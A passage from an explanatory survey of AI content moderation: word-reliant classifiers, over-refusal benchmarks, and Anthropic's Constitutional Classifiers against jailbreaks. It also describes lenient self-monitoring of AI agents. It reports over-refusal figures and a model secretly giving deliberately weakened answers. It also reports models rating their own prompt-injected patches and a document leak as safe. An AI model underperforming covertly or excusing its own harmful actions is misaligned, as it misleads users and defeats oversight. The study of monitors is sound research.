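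The system is still strict. On XSTest, a benchmark for excessive refusals, its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 0.904, compared with 0.951 for the rival filter Qwen3Guard. Fei and colleagues attribute the gap to deliberately being more careful with children. They tested the system's main modules separately but didn't compare the keyword list with and without pruning, so their tests don't show how many legitimate questions the pruning kept from being blocked.

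## Twitch AutoMod and AI moderators: classifiers that still react to words

A trained classifier can use context, but it learns whatever helps it label its training examples. If most of the hateful examples contain slurs and most of the acceptable ones don't, it can score well just by recognising slurs. It then works much like a word list that nobody can read. Researchers can test for this by changing a message's words while keeping its meaning, or by using the same words in a harmless message.

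### Testing AutoMod on sealed channels

Twitch is a live video site where viewers comment in a chat beside the broadcast. Its AutoMod tool uses machine learning to hold back suspect messages until the broadcaster or a moderator allows or rejects them. The broadcaster chooses one of five filtering levels, from none to maximum, for each kind of unwanted message.

In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), Shukla, Chong and colleagues audited AutoMod's hate speech filters in December 2024 and January 2025. They opened channels that only they could see, to keep the messages from the public. One automated account posted comments, another recorded which ones appeared in the chat, and a third received Twitch's notices of what AutoMod had held and why. The team sent more than 107,000 already labeled comments from four research datasets.

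The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) consists of social media posts. The Implicit Hate Corpus contains tweets that express hatred indirectly, through stereotypes or insinuation. ToxiGen contains similarly indirect statements about minorities, written by GPT-3. For DynaHate, trained annotators wrote messages designed to fool hate speech classifiers. The table shows AutoMod's results at its strictest setting.

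| Dataset | Hateful comments blocked (recall) | Acceptable comments blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBIC | 19% | 9% | 42% |
| DynaHate | 41% | 41% | 54% |
| ToxiGen | 7% | 2% | 86% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | 6% | 3% | 70% |
| All four | 22% | 16% | 56% |

AutoMod blocked only 22% of the hateful comments. It blocked a low share of posts from SBIC, even though the count included only posts that every annotator had found offensive. A broadcaster can't prevent many of these misses by choosing a stricter level. On the Implicit Hate Corpus, recall was 5.3% at the lowest active level and 6.4% at the highest.

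On DynaHate, AutoMod blocked 41% of the hateful messages and 41% of the acceptable ones, so it did no better than blocking messages at random. DynaHate's writers had tried to break the usual link between offensive words and hateful meaning, and AutoMod seems to have relied mostly on that link. The researchers used a language model to look for swear words, and it found profanity in nearly 73% of the messages that AutoMod wrongly blocked and none in about 90% of the hateful messages that AutoMod missed.

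Some messages never reached AutoMod, appearing neither in the chat nor among the held messages. Most of them contained particular slurs, so Shukla and colleagues suspect that Twitch runs a site-wide blocklist before AutoMod. When they switched off AutoMod's filter for race and religion, this earlier stage accounted for 37% of the blocked hate against Black people, but only 6% against Jewish people and 9% against Muslims. The difference may reflect which slurs are on the list.

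### The same insult with and without a slur

To directly test AutoMod's reliance on words, the researchers took 110 offensive SBIC posts that it had missed and checked that none contained a slur. They then replaced the name of the group in each post with a slur for the same group, and AutoMod blocked all 110.

The two versions of each post differ only in what they call the group. Both are hateful and break Twitch's rules, so a classifier that judged meaning would have blocked both. AutoMod correctly blocked the version with the slur but wrongly allowed the original. The jump from 0% to 100% exaggerates the effect, though, because the researchers chose only posts that AutoMod had missed. AutoMod would have blocked about 19% of a random sample of hateful SBIC posts before any change.

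The researchers also tested harmless messages containing sensitive words. Twitch's guidelines allow some otherwise prohibited terms when the speaker clearly means to empower people or show affection. They chose 20 sensitive words and phrases, none of them slurs, and had GPT-4o write sentences that used them to educate or encourage, such as "All LGBTQ people should live freely". AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these sentences at its middle setting and 98.5% at its strictest. The paper's summary gives the figure as "up to 89.5%", which understates the result at the strictest setting.

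Together, the two tests are stronger evidence that the classifier reacts to words than either is alone. A classifier that judged meaning might miss insults without slurs if its threshold for blocking were too high, or block encouraging sentences if the threshold were too low, but it is hard to explain how it could do both.

The researchers chose the sensitive phrases by hand, so the 98.5% figure doesn't measure how often AutoMod blocks ordinary harmless chat. It blocked 9% of acceptable SBIC posts. Some of the test sentences used swear words proudly, and a broadcaster with a young audience might want those held. A moderator can release a held message, but in a fast chat the conversation may have moved on by then.

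AutoMod also seems to classify each message separately. It blocked 35 of 100 hateful posts when the researchers sent them alone, and the same 35 when they mixed in 100 harmless posts. This is only weak evidence that AutoMod ignores context, however, since unrelated posts add little that should change how a message is classified. The researchers told Twitch about their findings before publishing them, and Twitch may have changed AutoMod since.

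### Commercial services that also screen chatbots

AutoMod reads messages that people write to each other, so its 22% recall is weak evidence of how well a similar classifier would screen a chatbot's replies, which are usually longer and more formal. Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves, also matter less for a chatbot because it isn't a member of any such group. But a chatbot often has to mention sensitive words when it answers questions about history, religion or health. A classifier that blocked "ISIS is a terrorist organization", part of one of the test sentences, would seriously hinder a history lesson.

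Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, tested five commercial text-screening services for developers. One is OpenAI's moderation service, which also filters hate speech in ChatGPT, according to the study. The team sent about five million queries with texts from four datasets between March and August 2024. The table shows results for two of the datasets. HateXplain contains short and mostly explicit posts, while much of the hate in SBIC is implicit.

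| Service | HateXplain: acceptable texts flagged | HateXplain: hateful texts missed | SBIC: acceptable texts flagged | SBIC: hateful texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 44% | 20% | 13% | 25% |
| Google Natural Language | 77% | 4% | 50% | 22% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 61% | 10% | 32% | 42% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 41% | 9% | 9% | 53% |
| Perspective (Google's Jigsaw) | 42% | 21% | 22% | 55% |

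All five services flagged more acceptable texts on HateXplain and missed more hateful ones on SBIC. This could be because explicit words strongly affected their scores, though the datasets also differ in other ways. Hartmann and colleagues think poorly chosen thresholds may also have caused some of the mistakes.

To isolate the effect of words, Hartmann and colleagues replaced the name of a minority group with that of the corresponding majority in thousands of sentences. This shouldn't change how hateful a neutral sentence is, but sentences containing "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, than the same sentences with the majority term. A gap that large can easily push a harmless sentence over a threshold. OpenAI's service showed the least bias of this kind.

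A classifier can pick up this bias from its training data. In HateXplain, 85% of the sentences that contained one of the study's neutral terms for a minority group were labeled hate speech. A classifier trained on such data would often be right if it treated "gay" as a sign of hatred, but it would then misjudge ordinary sentences that mention gay people.

The researchers also masked words and measured how the score changed, to estimate how much each word contributed to a wrong verdict. On ToxiGen, the words that contributed most to OpenAI's wrongful flags included "gay", "kill" and "muslim", while positive words such as "lucky" and "health" contributed to its misses. Two researchers then read a sample of the mistakes. They attributed 15% of the wrongful flags by OpenAI's service to neutral sentences that named a group, 12% to factual descriptions, 10% to reclaimed slurs and 6% to replies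 that opposed hate speech. Flagging those replies shows the same confusion of use and mention that Gligorić and colleagues found. The two readers also judged that 10% of the supposedly wrongful flags were on text that really was hateful, so some of the apparent errors come from the datasets' labels.

The study provides less evidence about text written by models. A model generated part of ToxiGen, but the researchers did not test replies from a working chatbot. They cite earlier work by Mahomed and others, who had GPT write 3,309 synopses of popular American television shows and found that OpenAI's filter flagged a substantial share. A synopsis of a crime drama has to mention crimes, as a news report does.

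### Language models as moderators

A general language model is trained on far more text than a specialised classifier and can follow written rules, so it might rely less on particular words. Shukla and colleagues gave seven open models Twitch's guidelines and used them to classify 10,000 messages, half of them hateful. The models flagged between 72% and 86% of the hateful messages, while AutoMod flagged 24% of the same hateful messages.

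The published scores imply that the models also wrongly blocked more messages, flagging from about a fifth to more than a third of the acceptable ones, compared with roughly a sixth for AutoMod. They were still much better at separating hateful messages from acceptable ones, but a site that switched to them would have to deal with more complaints. The comparison used the general datasets rather than the encouraging sentences, so it doesn't show whether the models would have allowed those.

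*Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) investigated the cause of such wrongful flags. The researchers collected about 78,000 comments that people had judged harmless, and had GPT-4o-mini sort them by whether they contained an offensive term. GPT-4o then judged whether each comment was toxic. About half of the comments it wrongly flagged contained no offensive term.

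Across the three datasets together, a harmless comment with an offensive term was still roughly five times as likely to be flagged as one without. Only about 16% of the harmless comments contained such a term, but they produced about half of the wrongful flags. All eleven models that the researchers tested on one dataset made more wrongful flags when offensive terms were present, though larger models generally made fewer than smaller ones.

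A blocklist could not explain the other half of GPT-4o's wrongful flags. Wang and colleagues suspected that models fill in missing context when they judge a short comment. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, flagged "Yes you are.", which could be encouragement or part of a quarrel. The researchers gave three models short, harmless comments without offensive terms and asked who had probably written each one and in what situation.

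Software then measured how closely each imagined situation, and the comment itself, matched various topics. For each topic, the researchers calculated:

score = share of comments whose imagined situation is closer to the topic than the comment is − share whose imagined situation is further from it

The researchers subtracted the score for correctly passed comments from the score for wrongly flagged ones. The difference was strongly positive for debate, conspiracy and politics in all three models, so the models tended to treat wrongly flagged comments as if they came from arguments. The difference was negative for education.

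A model can invent such a situation without basing its verdict on it, so the researchers also added topic cues to the comments. This changed the rate of wrongful flags, which is better evidence that topics affect the verdict, and a developer could not fix that by taking words off a list.

But some of these errors are debatable. The datasets label "Can you read?" and "I hope you have no children in school" as harmless, though many people would take either as an insult. Without the rest of the conversation, neither a model nor a human reader can be sure. Longer training won't provide that context, but a developer can give the moderator more of the conversation.

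### Which words a model associates with harm

Researchers can also look inside a model for reactions to words. One way is to use a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing text. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained probes for 55 kinds of harm on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. Each probe learned from only ten harmful and ten harmless prompts, and could then score every word in a text.

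In the researchers' examples for the weapons probe, "weapons", "attack" and "chemical" consistently scored highly. That makes sense for a weapons probe, but a museum guide would contain the same words. Other high-scoring words made less sense, such as "say", "top" and "stopped" for employment scams, and "the", "Halifax" and "spokesman" for weapons. A developer who blocked any text containing a high-scoring word would have a word filter again, and it would block any text containing "the".

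A high score for "the" doesn't prove that the model associates that word with harm. The activations at each word also carry information about the words before it, so "the" may score highly in the middle of a sentence about a bombing. The probes were also unreliable on unfamiliar text, with average accuracy falling from 90% on prompts like those used in training to 65% on other datasets.

The 55 probes also measured nearly the same thing. In almost every layer of the model, a single direction in activation space accounted for at least 95% of the variation among them. The model may represent harmfulness in general, but the researchers used the same source of harmless prompts throughout, so the probes may partly have learned what distinguishes that source from the harmful questions.

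### XSTest and harmless questions with alarming words

XSTest, the standard test for this fault, contains 250 harmless prompts with alarming words and 200 harmful prompts for comparison. A harmless prompt might ask how to "kill" a computer process. Röttger and colleagues designed the test to find chatbots that refuse too readily. Researchers now also use it to test guardrails, the models that screen prompts before a chatbot answers them.

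Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, built a guardrail called ARBITER that has to consider a harmless reading of each prompt. It works in four steps:

1. It writes a short argument that the prompt is safe.
2. It writes a short argument that the prompt is unsafe.
3. It compares the two arguments.
4. It gives a verdict and, if the verdict is "unsafe", lists the phrases responsible.

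The table compares ARBITER with guardrails whose results Islam and colleagues took from another 2026 paper. The counts for those guardrails are calculated from their published precision and recall.

| Guardrail | Harmless prompts flagged, of 250 | Harmful prompts missed, of 200 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 8 | 40 | 87.0% |
| LlamaGuard4-12B | 17 | 45 | 83.3% |
| GradSafe (Llama-3.1-8B) | 24 | 13 | 91.0% |
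| RLShield (Llama-2-7B) | 29 | 7 | 91.5% |
| RLShield (Llama-3.1-8B) | 9 | 18 | 93.1% |
| ARBITER | 12 | 6 | 95.6% |

ARBITER has the best F1 score, mainly because it misses few harmful prompts. XSTest was designed to measure how often guardrails flag harmless prompts, and LlamaGuard3-8B and the newer version of RLShield did this slightly less often than ARBITER. A guardrail can easily avoid wrongful blocks by flagging very little, so the 2026 improvement is that ARBITER keeps both kinds of error low. Its score is close to the one Fei and colleagues reported for Qwen3Guard.

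A model that does well on XSTest may still block many harmless prompts elsewhere. The same version of ARBITER flagged 4.8% of the harmless prompts in XSTest but 38% of the safe prompts in AEGIS2.0, another safety dataset. A version trained on AEGIS2.0 examples flagged only 13% of those safe prompts, which suggests that the two datasets use different standards for what counts as safe. XSTest is also small and public, so developers can train their models on similar questions.

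ARBITER's reasoning is also slow, taking about 0.66 seconds per prompt on one Nvidia H100 chip, ten times as long as a similar guardrail that gave only a verdict. That delay might be acceptable before a long chatbot reply, but a site that checks thousands of chat messages a second would need about ten times as many chips to run it.

### Classifiers that read a written policy

Most classifiers learn what to block from training examples, and the developer has to retrain them when the rules change. A policy-reading classifier, such as OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-safeguard, receives the developer's written policy along with the message it judges. The model reasons about how the policy applies and returns a label, with a short explanation if the developer asks for one. Changes to the policy take effect as soon as the developer edits the text.

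OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, prepared with the safety organisation ROOST, recommends four parts for a policy: instructions, definitions of terms, criteria for what is and isn't allowed, and a few borderline examples. A sample policy for protecting teenagers shows how a policy written this way can separate use from mention. It allows the question "Why is the Benadryl Challenge dangerous?" but prohibits "You should totally try the Benadryl challenge", although both contain the challenge's name.

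The same method could help with verbal tics. A developer could give a separate classifier a policy that allows creatures in answers about games, folklore or animals and prohibits them as metaphors in answers about software. The classifier would need both the user's question and the reply as input, as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers do for a different purpose. In Codex, OpenAI instead relied on the model that overused "goblin" to judge each use.

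OpenAI advises policy writers to avoid vague words such as "usually" and recommends sending ambiguous cases to a person. The model can handle policies of about 10,000 tokens, but early tests suggest that 400 to 600 tokens works best. Putting several policies in one prompt slightly reduces accuracy, so a provider that wanted to cover all 31 risks in China's standard would have to accept lower accuracy or pay for many separate checks of each message.

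Because the policy-reading model is slow and expensive to run, OpenAI first uses small, high-recall classifiers to select text that might be relevant, and sends only that text to the model. These classifiers should miss less than a word list would, though they may also send more text to the model.

The guide offers advice, not an independent test of accuracy, and it says that conventional classifiers trained on thousands of examples will probably do better at a given task. A policy-reading model is therefore most useful when the rules change often or the developer has few examples. Once people have checked enough of the model's labels, the developer could use them to train a faster classifier.

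The explanations can help a person find a badly written rule, but they may not show how the model reached its verdict. Two people read 200 of ARBITER's reasoning texts and found that the conclusion matched the final label in only about 85% of them. In the rest, a reviewer who checked only the reasoning could have approved a verdict that the reasoning didn't support.

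## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers: judging a reply together with its question

Anthropic uses written rules to generate the examples that train its Constitutional Classifiers, whereas OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reads a written policy each time it judges a message. The classifiers screen conversations with Claude models for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their main purpose is to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that make a model answer nearly every forbidden question in a field. Someone without scientific training would need reliable help at many steps to build one of these weapons, so one leaked answer matters much less than a method that works every time.

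### From written rules to a trained classifier

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how they built the first version:

1. People write a "constitution", which lists forbidden content, such as how to buy restricted chemicals, and allowed content, such as school chemistry.
2. A language model without the usual safety training writes requests on the listed topics, then harmful and harmless replies to them.
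3. Another model removes examples in which the writer refused by mistake.
4. The researchers multiply the examples by having them translated, reworded and disguised in various ways.
5. They fine-tune language models on the results, together with harmless text from contractors.

This produced two classifiers, one that read the user's request and one that read only the reply. The second updated its score after every token, so the system could stop the reply as soon as the score crossed a threshold. In a test with 10,000 replies to attempted jailbreaks, a model graded the cut-off text and flagged harmful information in only about 1% of cases.

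Without the examples generated from the list of allowed content, the classifiers were much worse at catching harmful text. The researchers think these examples help a classifier recognise the harmless questions used to set its threshold.

### Refusals and compute in the first version

People competing for prizes of up to $15,000 spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get past a prototype. None of them found a method that answered all ten target questions in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site.

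Sharma and colleagues then trained a more selective version that covered only chemical weapons. On 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points (19 conversations), with a margin of error of roughly 0.17 points either way.

The wrongful blocks were spread unevenly. The classifiers blocked an extra 3.4% of 1,000 harmless chemistry conversations from a public collection, about nine times the general rate. They blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, the broad exam used in the Deep Ignorance tests, but 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder science exam. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, so the researchers think the small ones didn't understand the chemistry well enough. The small classifiers may also have reacted to technical vocabulary, as AutoMod did to sensitive words, but the researchers didn't test this by changing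 the wording.

Sharma and colleagues estimated that the classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, based on Anthropic's prices per token and the lengths of 1,000 real requests and replies. The requests averaged about 19,300 tokens and the replies about 600, so nearly all of the added cost came from processing the requests.

### Why the question and the reply belong together

The reply classifier in the first version had no access to the question. "Combine the two and leave the mixture overnight" is fine in a bread recipe but dangerous in instructions for a weapon, and the sentence alone doesn't indicate which one it came from. Further testing found jailbreaks in which the request and the reply each looked harmless when read separately.

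In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with one exchange classifier, which reads the request and then rescores the whole exchange as the reply grows. The classifier they had trained to read requests also worked on exchanges, so it needed no special training. But it also had to read the replies, which a smaller model had done before, so the safeguards needed 50% more computation.

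Anthropic offset the extra compute with a cascade, in which a smaller classifier checked every exchange and passed about 10% of them to a larger one. Together with other savings, this cut compute to less than a fifth of what the single exchange classifier used. The smaller classifier accounted for about 77% of the remaining compute because it still had to process every exchange.

### A first check that reads the model's activations

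The final version replaces the separate first classifier with a linear probe, which reuses the activations Claude already computes at every token as it writes. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

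The probes that Shah and colleagues trained sometimes gave high scores to words such as "the". Anthropic's probe averages its scores over neighbouring tokens (16 of them during training), so one odd spike can't stop a reply. Each training label covers a whole exchange, even when a harmful exchange begins harmlessly, so training gives the most weight to the tokens with the highest harm scores. This avoids penalising the probe for treating the opening of a harmful exchange as harmless, but heavily penalises high scores in a harmless one.

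When the probe's score crosses a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, reads the exchange. The system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose the probe gives an exchange a score of 2, which suggests harm, and the classifier gives it −4, which suggests no harm. The final score is 1.1 − 1.8, or −0.7, because the classifier's stronger score outweighs the probe's. The first-stage probe still has slightly more than half of the weight, whereas in the Deep Ignorance cascade, which started with a word list, the second stage alone decided.

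A December 2025 trial scored live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on the results, which is called a shadow deployment. Of every million requests, the probe sent about 55,000 (5.5%) to the second stage, which flagged about 500 (0.05% of all requests).

### What the refusal figures count

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. Compute is shown relative to the first system, their reconstruction of the 2025 design. The last column counts the serious jailbreaks that paid testers found. A jailbreak was serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

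| System | Requests refused | Per million | Compute | Serious jailbreaks found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and reply | 0.073% | 730 | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One exchange classifier | 0.038% | 380 | 150 | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 0.036% | 360 | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 0.050% | 500 | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 |

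There were so few jailbreaks that any one of the three newer systems could have done better than the old one by chance, though all three did better. The contest rules and the guarded models also changed between tests.

The largest gain is in compute. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a post about the paper, says the final system would add roughly 1% to the cost of serving Claude Opus 4. The trial used Sonnet 4.5, a cheaper model, where the same second-stage classifier would presumably add a larger percentage.

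The post also says that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the 0.38% came from a sample of conversations and covered only chemical weapons, while the newer system covers all four kinds. Sharma and colleagues also reported a rate of about 1.74% for improved classifiers with broader rules. The fall is 97% when measured against that rate, but less than a third when measured against the reconstruction in the table. The two systems in between refused fewer requests than the final one.

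Anthropic describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, whereas Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused. Some of the 500 refused requests per million may therefore have been about weapons. If a million requests included 100 about weapons and the system blocked all of them, the other 400 blocks would be mistakes and its precision would be 20%. Neither paper reports how many of the requests blocked in real traffic should have been blocked.

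### Training examples written by models

Language models wrote the harmful and harmless examples used to train these classifiers. A developer can therefore change the rules quickly by adding a topic, generating thousands of new examples and retraining. This also avoids asking people to write large amounts of dangerous text. But gaps in the examples may carry over to the classifier. If the harmless chemistry examples rarely go beyond school level, the classifier trains on few harmless research questions. That would be consistent with its blocking 26% of GPQA questions, since the published list of harmless chemistry consists largely of household, industrial and school topics.

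Sharma and colleagues found that a classifier's performance depends on the model it is built from. They trained classifiers from several versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku on the same data. The version that had only been through pretraining made the best classifier, and versions with further training, including safety training, did worse. The researchers' tentative explanation is that safety training may have given the model a broader idea of harm, such as treating every discussion of explosives as dangerous, which conflicted with the classifier's narrower rules.

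Neither paper compares classifiers trained on model-written examples with classifiers trained on human-written ones, so the effect of blind spots in the model that wrote the examples is untested. The human testers provided some independent evidence, because they could try requests that no model had written, but models still graded the answers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that training data closer to real traffic could produce better classifiers.

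### A check built from the model it polices

The probe depends on Claude in another way, since it can only use what Claude has computed. The papers tested the benefits of this fairly well. With every system set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, the probe did nearly as well as the Haiku 4.5 classifier on about 7,000 attempted jailbreaks and needed almost no extra computation. However, it flagged more harmless science requests. Combining the probe with the classifier worked better than using either alone or combining two separate classifiers.

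Cunningham and colleagues attribute this to the probe picking up different signals. The probe's scores agreed less with the Haiku classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. That is encouraging, but they measured agreement on attempted jailbreaks, not ordinary traffic. The probe and the classifier can also give different scores and still miss some of the same attacks. Later work on monitors measures shared mistakes more directly.

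The corresponding risk is that Claude may not represent some dangerous request as dangerous. The probe would then have little to detect, and the exchange would never reach the second classifier. The paper has no experiment on this. In the experiments on Sonnet 4, the probe's training labels came from a classifier fine-tuned from Sonnet 4, so the activations and the judgements of what was harmful both came from the same model. Labels taken directly from the synthetic examples gave similar results, which is some reassurance about the labels but not about the activations.

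Anthropic also says its probes are harder to fool, because an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal activations. Human attackers tested the whole system, so the results don't establish that the probe alone is harder to fool.

Developers have also studied such probes for Google's Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites earlier work in which a probe followed by a language model kept most of the language model's performance while using little more compute than the probe alone.

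### What happens to a flagged request in Claude Fable 5

The low refusal rates in the papers come from classifiers with a narrow target. The classifiers for Claude Fable 5, a more capable model that Anthropic released in June 2026, had a much broader one. They also covered cybersecurity, and at launch they blocked almost all biology queries. Anthropic hasn't published comparable refusal rates for them. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early estimate that more than 95% of sessions triggered no block. By that estimate, up to 50,000 sessions per million could have had at least one block, although a session may contain many requests.

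The system usually responds to a flagged request by telling the user and sending the request to a less capable model, rather than refusing. That model was Opus 4.8 at launch and Opus 5 by August. As in Latitude's compromise with OpenAI over AI Dungeon, a user whose request is wrongly flagged still gets an answer, but this doesn't help someone who needs the stronger model.

Many of the wrongful blocks are intentional. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic sets its cybersecurity classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knows are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, because a jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary reaches only those requests. After researchers at Amazon reported a way around the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also flagged more routine coding and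 debugging, though Anthropic gives no figure for the increase.

Anthropic later rewrote its biology rules so that the classifier would flag fewer harmless requests. It described the harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology requests then went to the weaker model about 85% less often in Anthropic's tests. Users could ask Fable 5 about lab results and symptoms, but the classifier still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists could not use Fable 5 for much of their work.

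One restriction was initially hidden from users. Fable 5 would give deliberately weakened answers to requests about developing advanced language models, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Hiding blocks keeps the people best placed to notice the classifier's mistakes from seeing and reporting them. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and announced that these requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8 too, according to Willison.

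### When the text can't settle the question

A classifier can't avoid every wrongful block by interpreting the exchange more accurately. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic snake venom. A vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack could send the same request, and the classifier would have to give both the same score. A developer would need information about the person to treat them differently.

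Anthropic therefore offers the same model in two forms. The public gets Fable, with the added safeguards, while vetted organisations can use Mythos, which has fewer. By the release of version 5.2, life scientists and security teams could apply through verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. By default, Mythos users must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring.

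On Terminal-Bench-Science, a broad test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes this small difference to tasks that triggered the safeguards. For cybersecurity and protein design, where the safeguards probably matter most, Anthropic published scores only for Mythos 5.2.

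## Models that judge their own work

Anthropic's final system sends a suspicious exchange to a second model. Many developers instead use self-monitoring, in which the model that produced some work also reviews it. A coding agent may write a patch, or set of changes to a program, and then decide whether it is good enough to use. OpenAI's goblin instruction also relied on self-monitoring, since the model in Codex had to judge its own metaphors. Self-monitoring takes little extra computation because the developer only adds a question to the end of a conversation that the model has already processed. But models often judge an action more leniently when the conversation presents it as their own.

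### One action, rated in different places

A chatbot conversation consists of turns, which the software marks as the user's or the assistant's. The model treats the assistant's turns as its own earlier replies. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, used this structure to test ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models rated actions in three arrangements:

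- In a fresh context, the action appears in a user's message in a new conversation.
- In the previous-turn arrangement, the action appears in an earlier assistant turn, and the user then asks for a rating.
- In the same-turn arrangement, the model produces the action and rates it in a single reply.

Self-attribution bias is the tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct in the second and third arrangements than in the first.

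The coding tests used SWE-bench, a collection of real programming problems with tests that show whether a patch works. In one experiment, models wrote patches and then rated the patches' correctness. Another used prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that a model will read. The researchers added code comments, disguised as notes from the maintainers, that contained requests for insecure changes. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed these requests, then had it rate the patches' security risk or decide whether to approve them. In the computer-use tests, models dealt with scam emails and malware pop-ups, or worked in a simulated company where they could leak confidential documents.

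To measure how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones, the researchers used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen working patch is rated higher than a randomly chosen failing one. Perfect ratings score 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in the previous-turn arrangement and 0.89 in the same-turn one. At 0.89, the rater ranks a failing patch above a working one roughly 11 times in 100, compared with once in 100 at 0.99. These figures come from a test on code by GPT-5 and are not an average over the ten models.

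The ratings of failing patches rose more than those of working ones, so the bias was largest on the patches a reviewer most needs to catch. If every rating had risen by the same amount, AUROC would not have changed, and a developer could have compensated by requiring a higher score.

In one setting, a model's bias toward its own work made it five times as likely to approve a patch that had followed a prompt injection. In the simulated company, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but at 0 when it had leaked them itself. Reversals in the other direction, where the model rated its own action as riskier, were five to ten times rarer. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason before it rated its own code didn't consistently reduce the bias.

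Khullar and colleagues found some bias in every model, though not in every combination of model and task. Their tests were short and simple, so they don't show how large the effect would be for an agent that works for hours.

### Why tests on fixed examples overrate these monitors

Developers usually test a monitor on a fixed set of labelled examples, as researchers did with Twitch's AutoMod. The monitor didn't write those examples, so they don't reproduce the situation in which it will judge its own work. When Khullar and colleagues placed one model's code in another model's assistant turn, most of the bias towards a model's own work disappeared. Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches with an AUROC of 0.99 even when the conversation presented them as Claude's.

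A developer who saw only that result would expect self-review to work almost perfectly, and might set the threshold wrongly. In a hypothetical case, bad patches in the fixed test score about 5 out of 10, so the developer approves anything that scores 7 or more. If the model gives its own bad patches two extra points, many of them will pass.

The comparison between models also rules out the possibility that the wording of the fresh-context question merely made models stricter, since they would then have been stricter about other models' code too. The exception was the set of scam emails and pop-ups, where ratings shifted noticeably even though the models hadn't produced the actions.

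Developers can avoid much of the problem by testing a monitor on work it has just produced, or by copying the work into a new conversation before asking the model to judge it. The second option takes more compute because the model has to process the work again. Developers could also use a different model, although two models can make the same mistakes.

### Does it matter what the model is told about authorship?

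Khullar and colleagues also showed models an insecure patch in a fresh context and told them either that they had written it or that another model had. This made little difference, and average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. The bias came from the patch's position in the conversation.

A later experiment did find an effect of labels. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten newer models choose 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200 prewritten sentences. Because the models wrote nothing themselves, judges couldn't use writing style to tell who had made a selection. The models then scored the selections from 1 to 7. Without labels, they didn't favour their own selections after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges.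 This result excludes two judges that used only two neighbouring scores for at least 81% of their ratings on each criterion.

Models scored a selection 0.43 points higher on average when the question labeled it "your own" than when it was attributed to another language model. All ten models showed this effect, which was the same whether the label was true or false. In a second test, with research proposals, the label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but slightly lowered feasibility scores.

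The two studies' results are closer than they seem. A shift of 0.43 on a scale from 1 to 7 corresponds to about 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 10, not much more than the differences that Khullar and colleagues treated as minor. Story ideas are also a matter of taste, so a label can influence their scores more easily than it can influence the score of a security hole. The structure of the conversation can reverse a judgement that a label would probably only shift slightly.

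*Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (2026) also found that framing affects how models explain failures. When a failure had no clear cause, models tended to blame circumstances if they played the agent that had failed, and to blame the agent if they played an auditor.

### The self-correction blind spot

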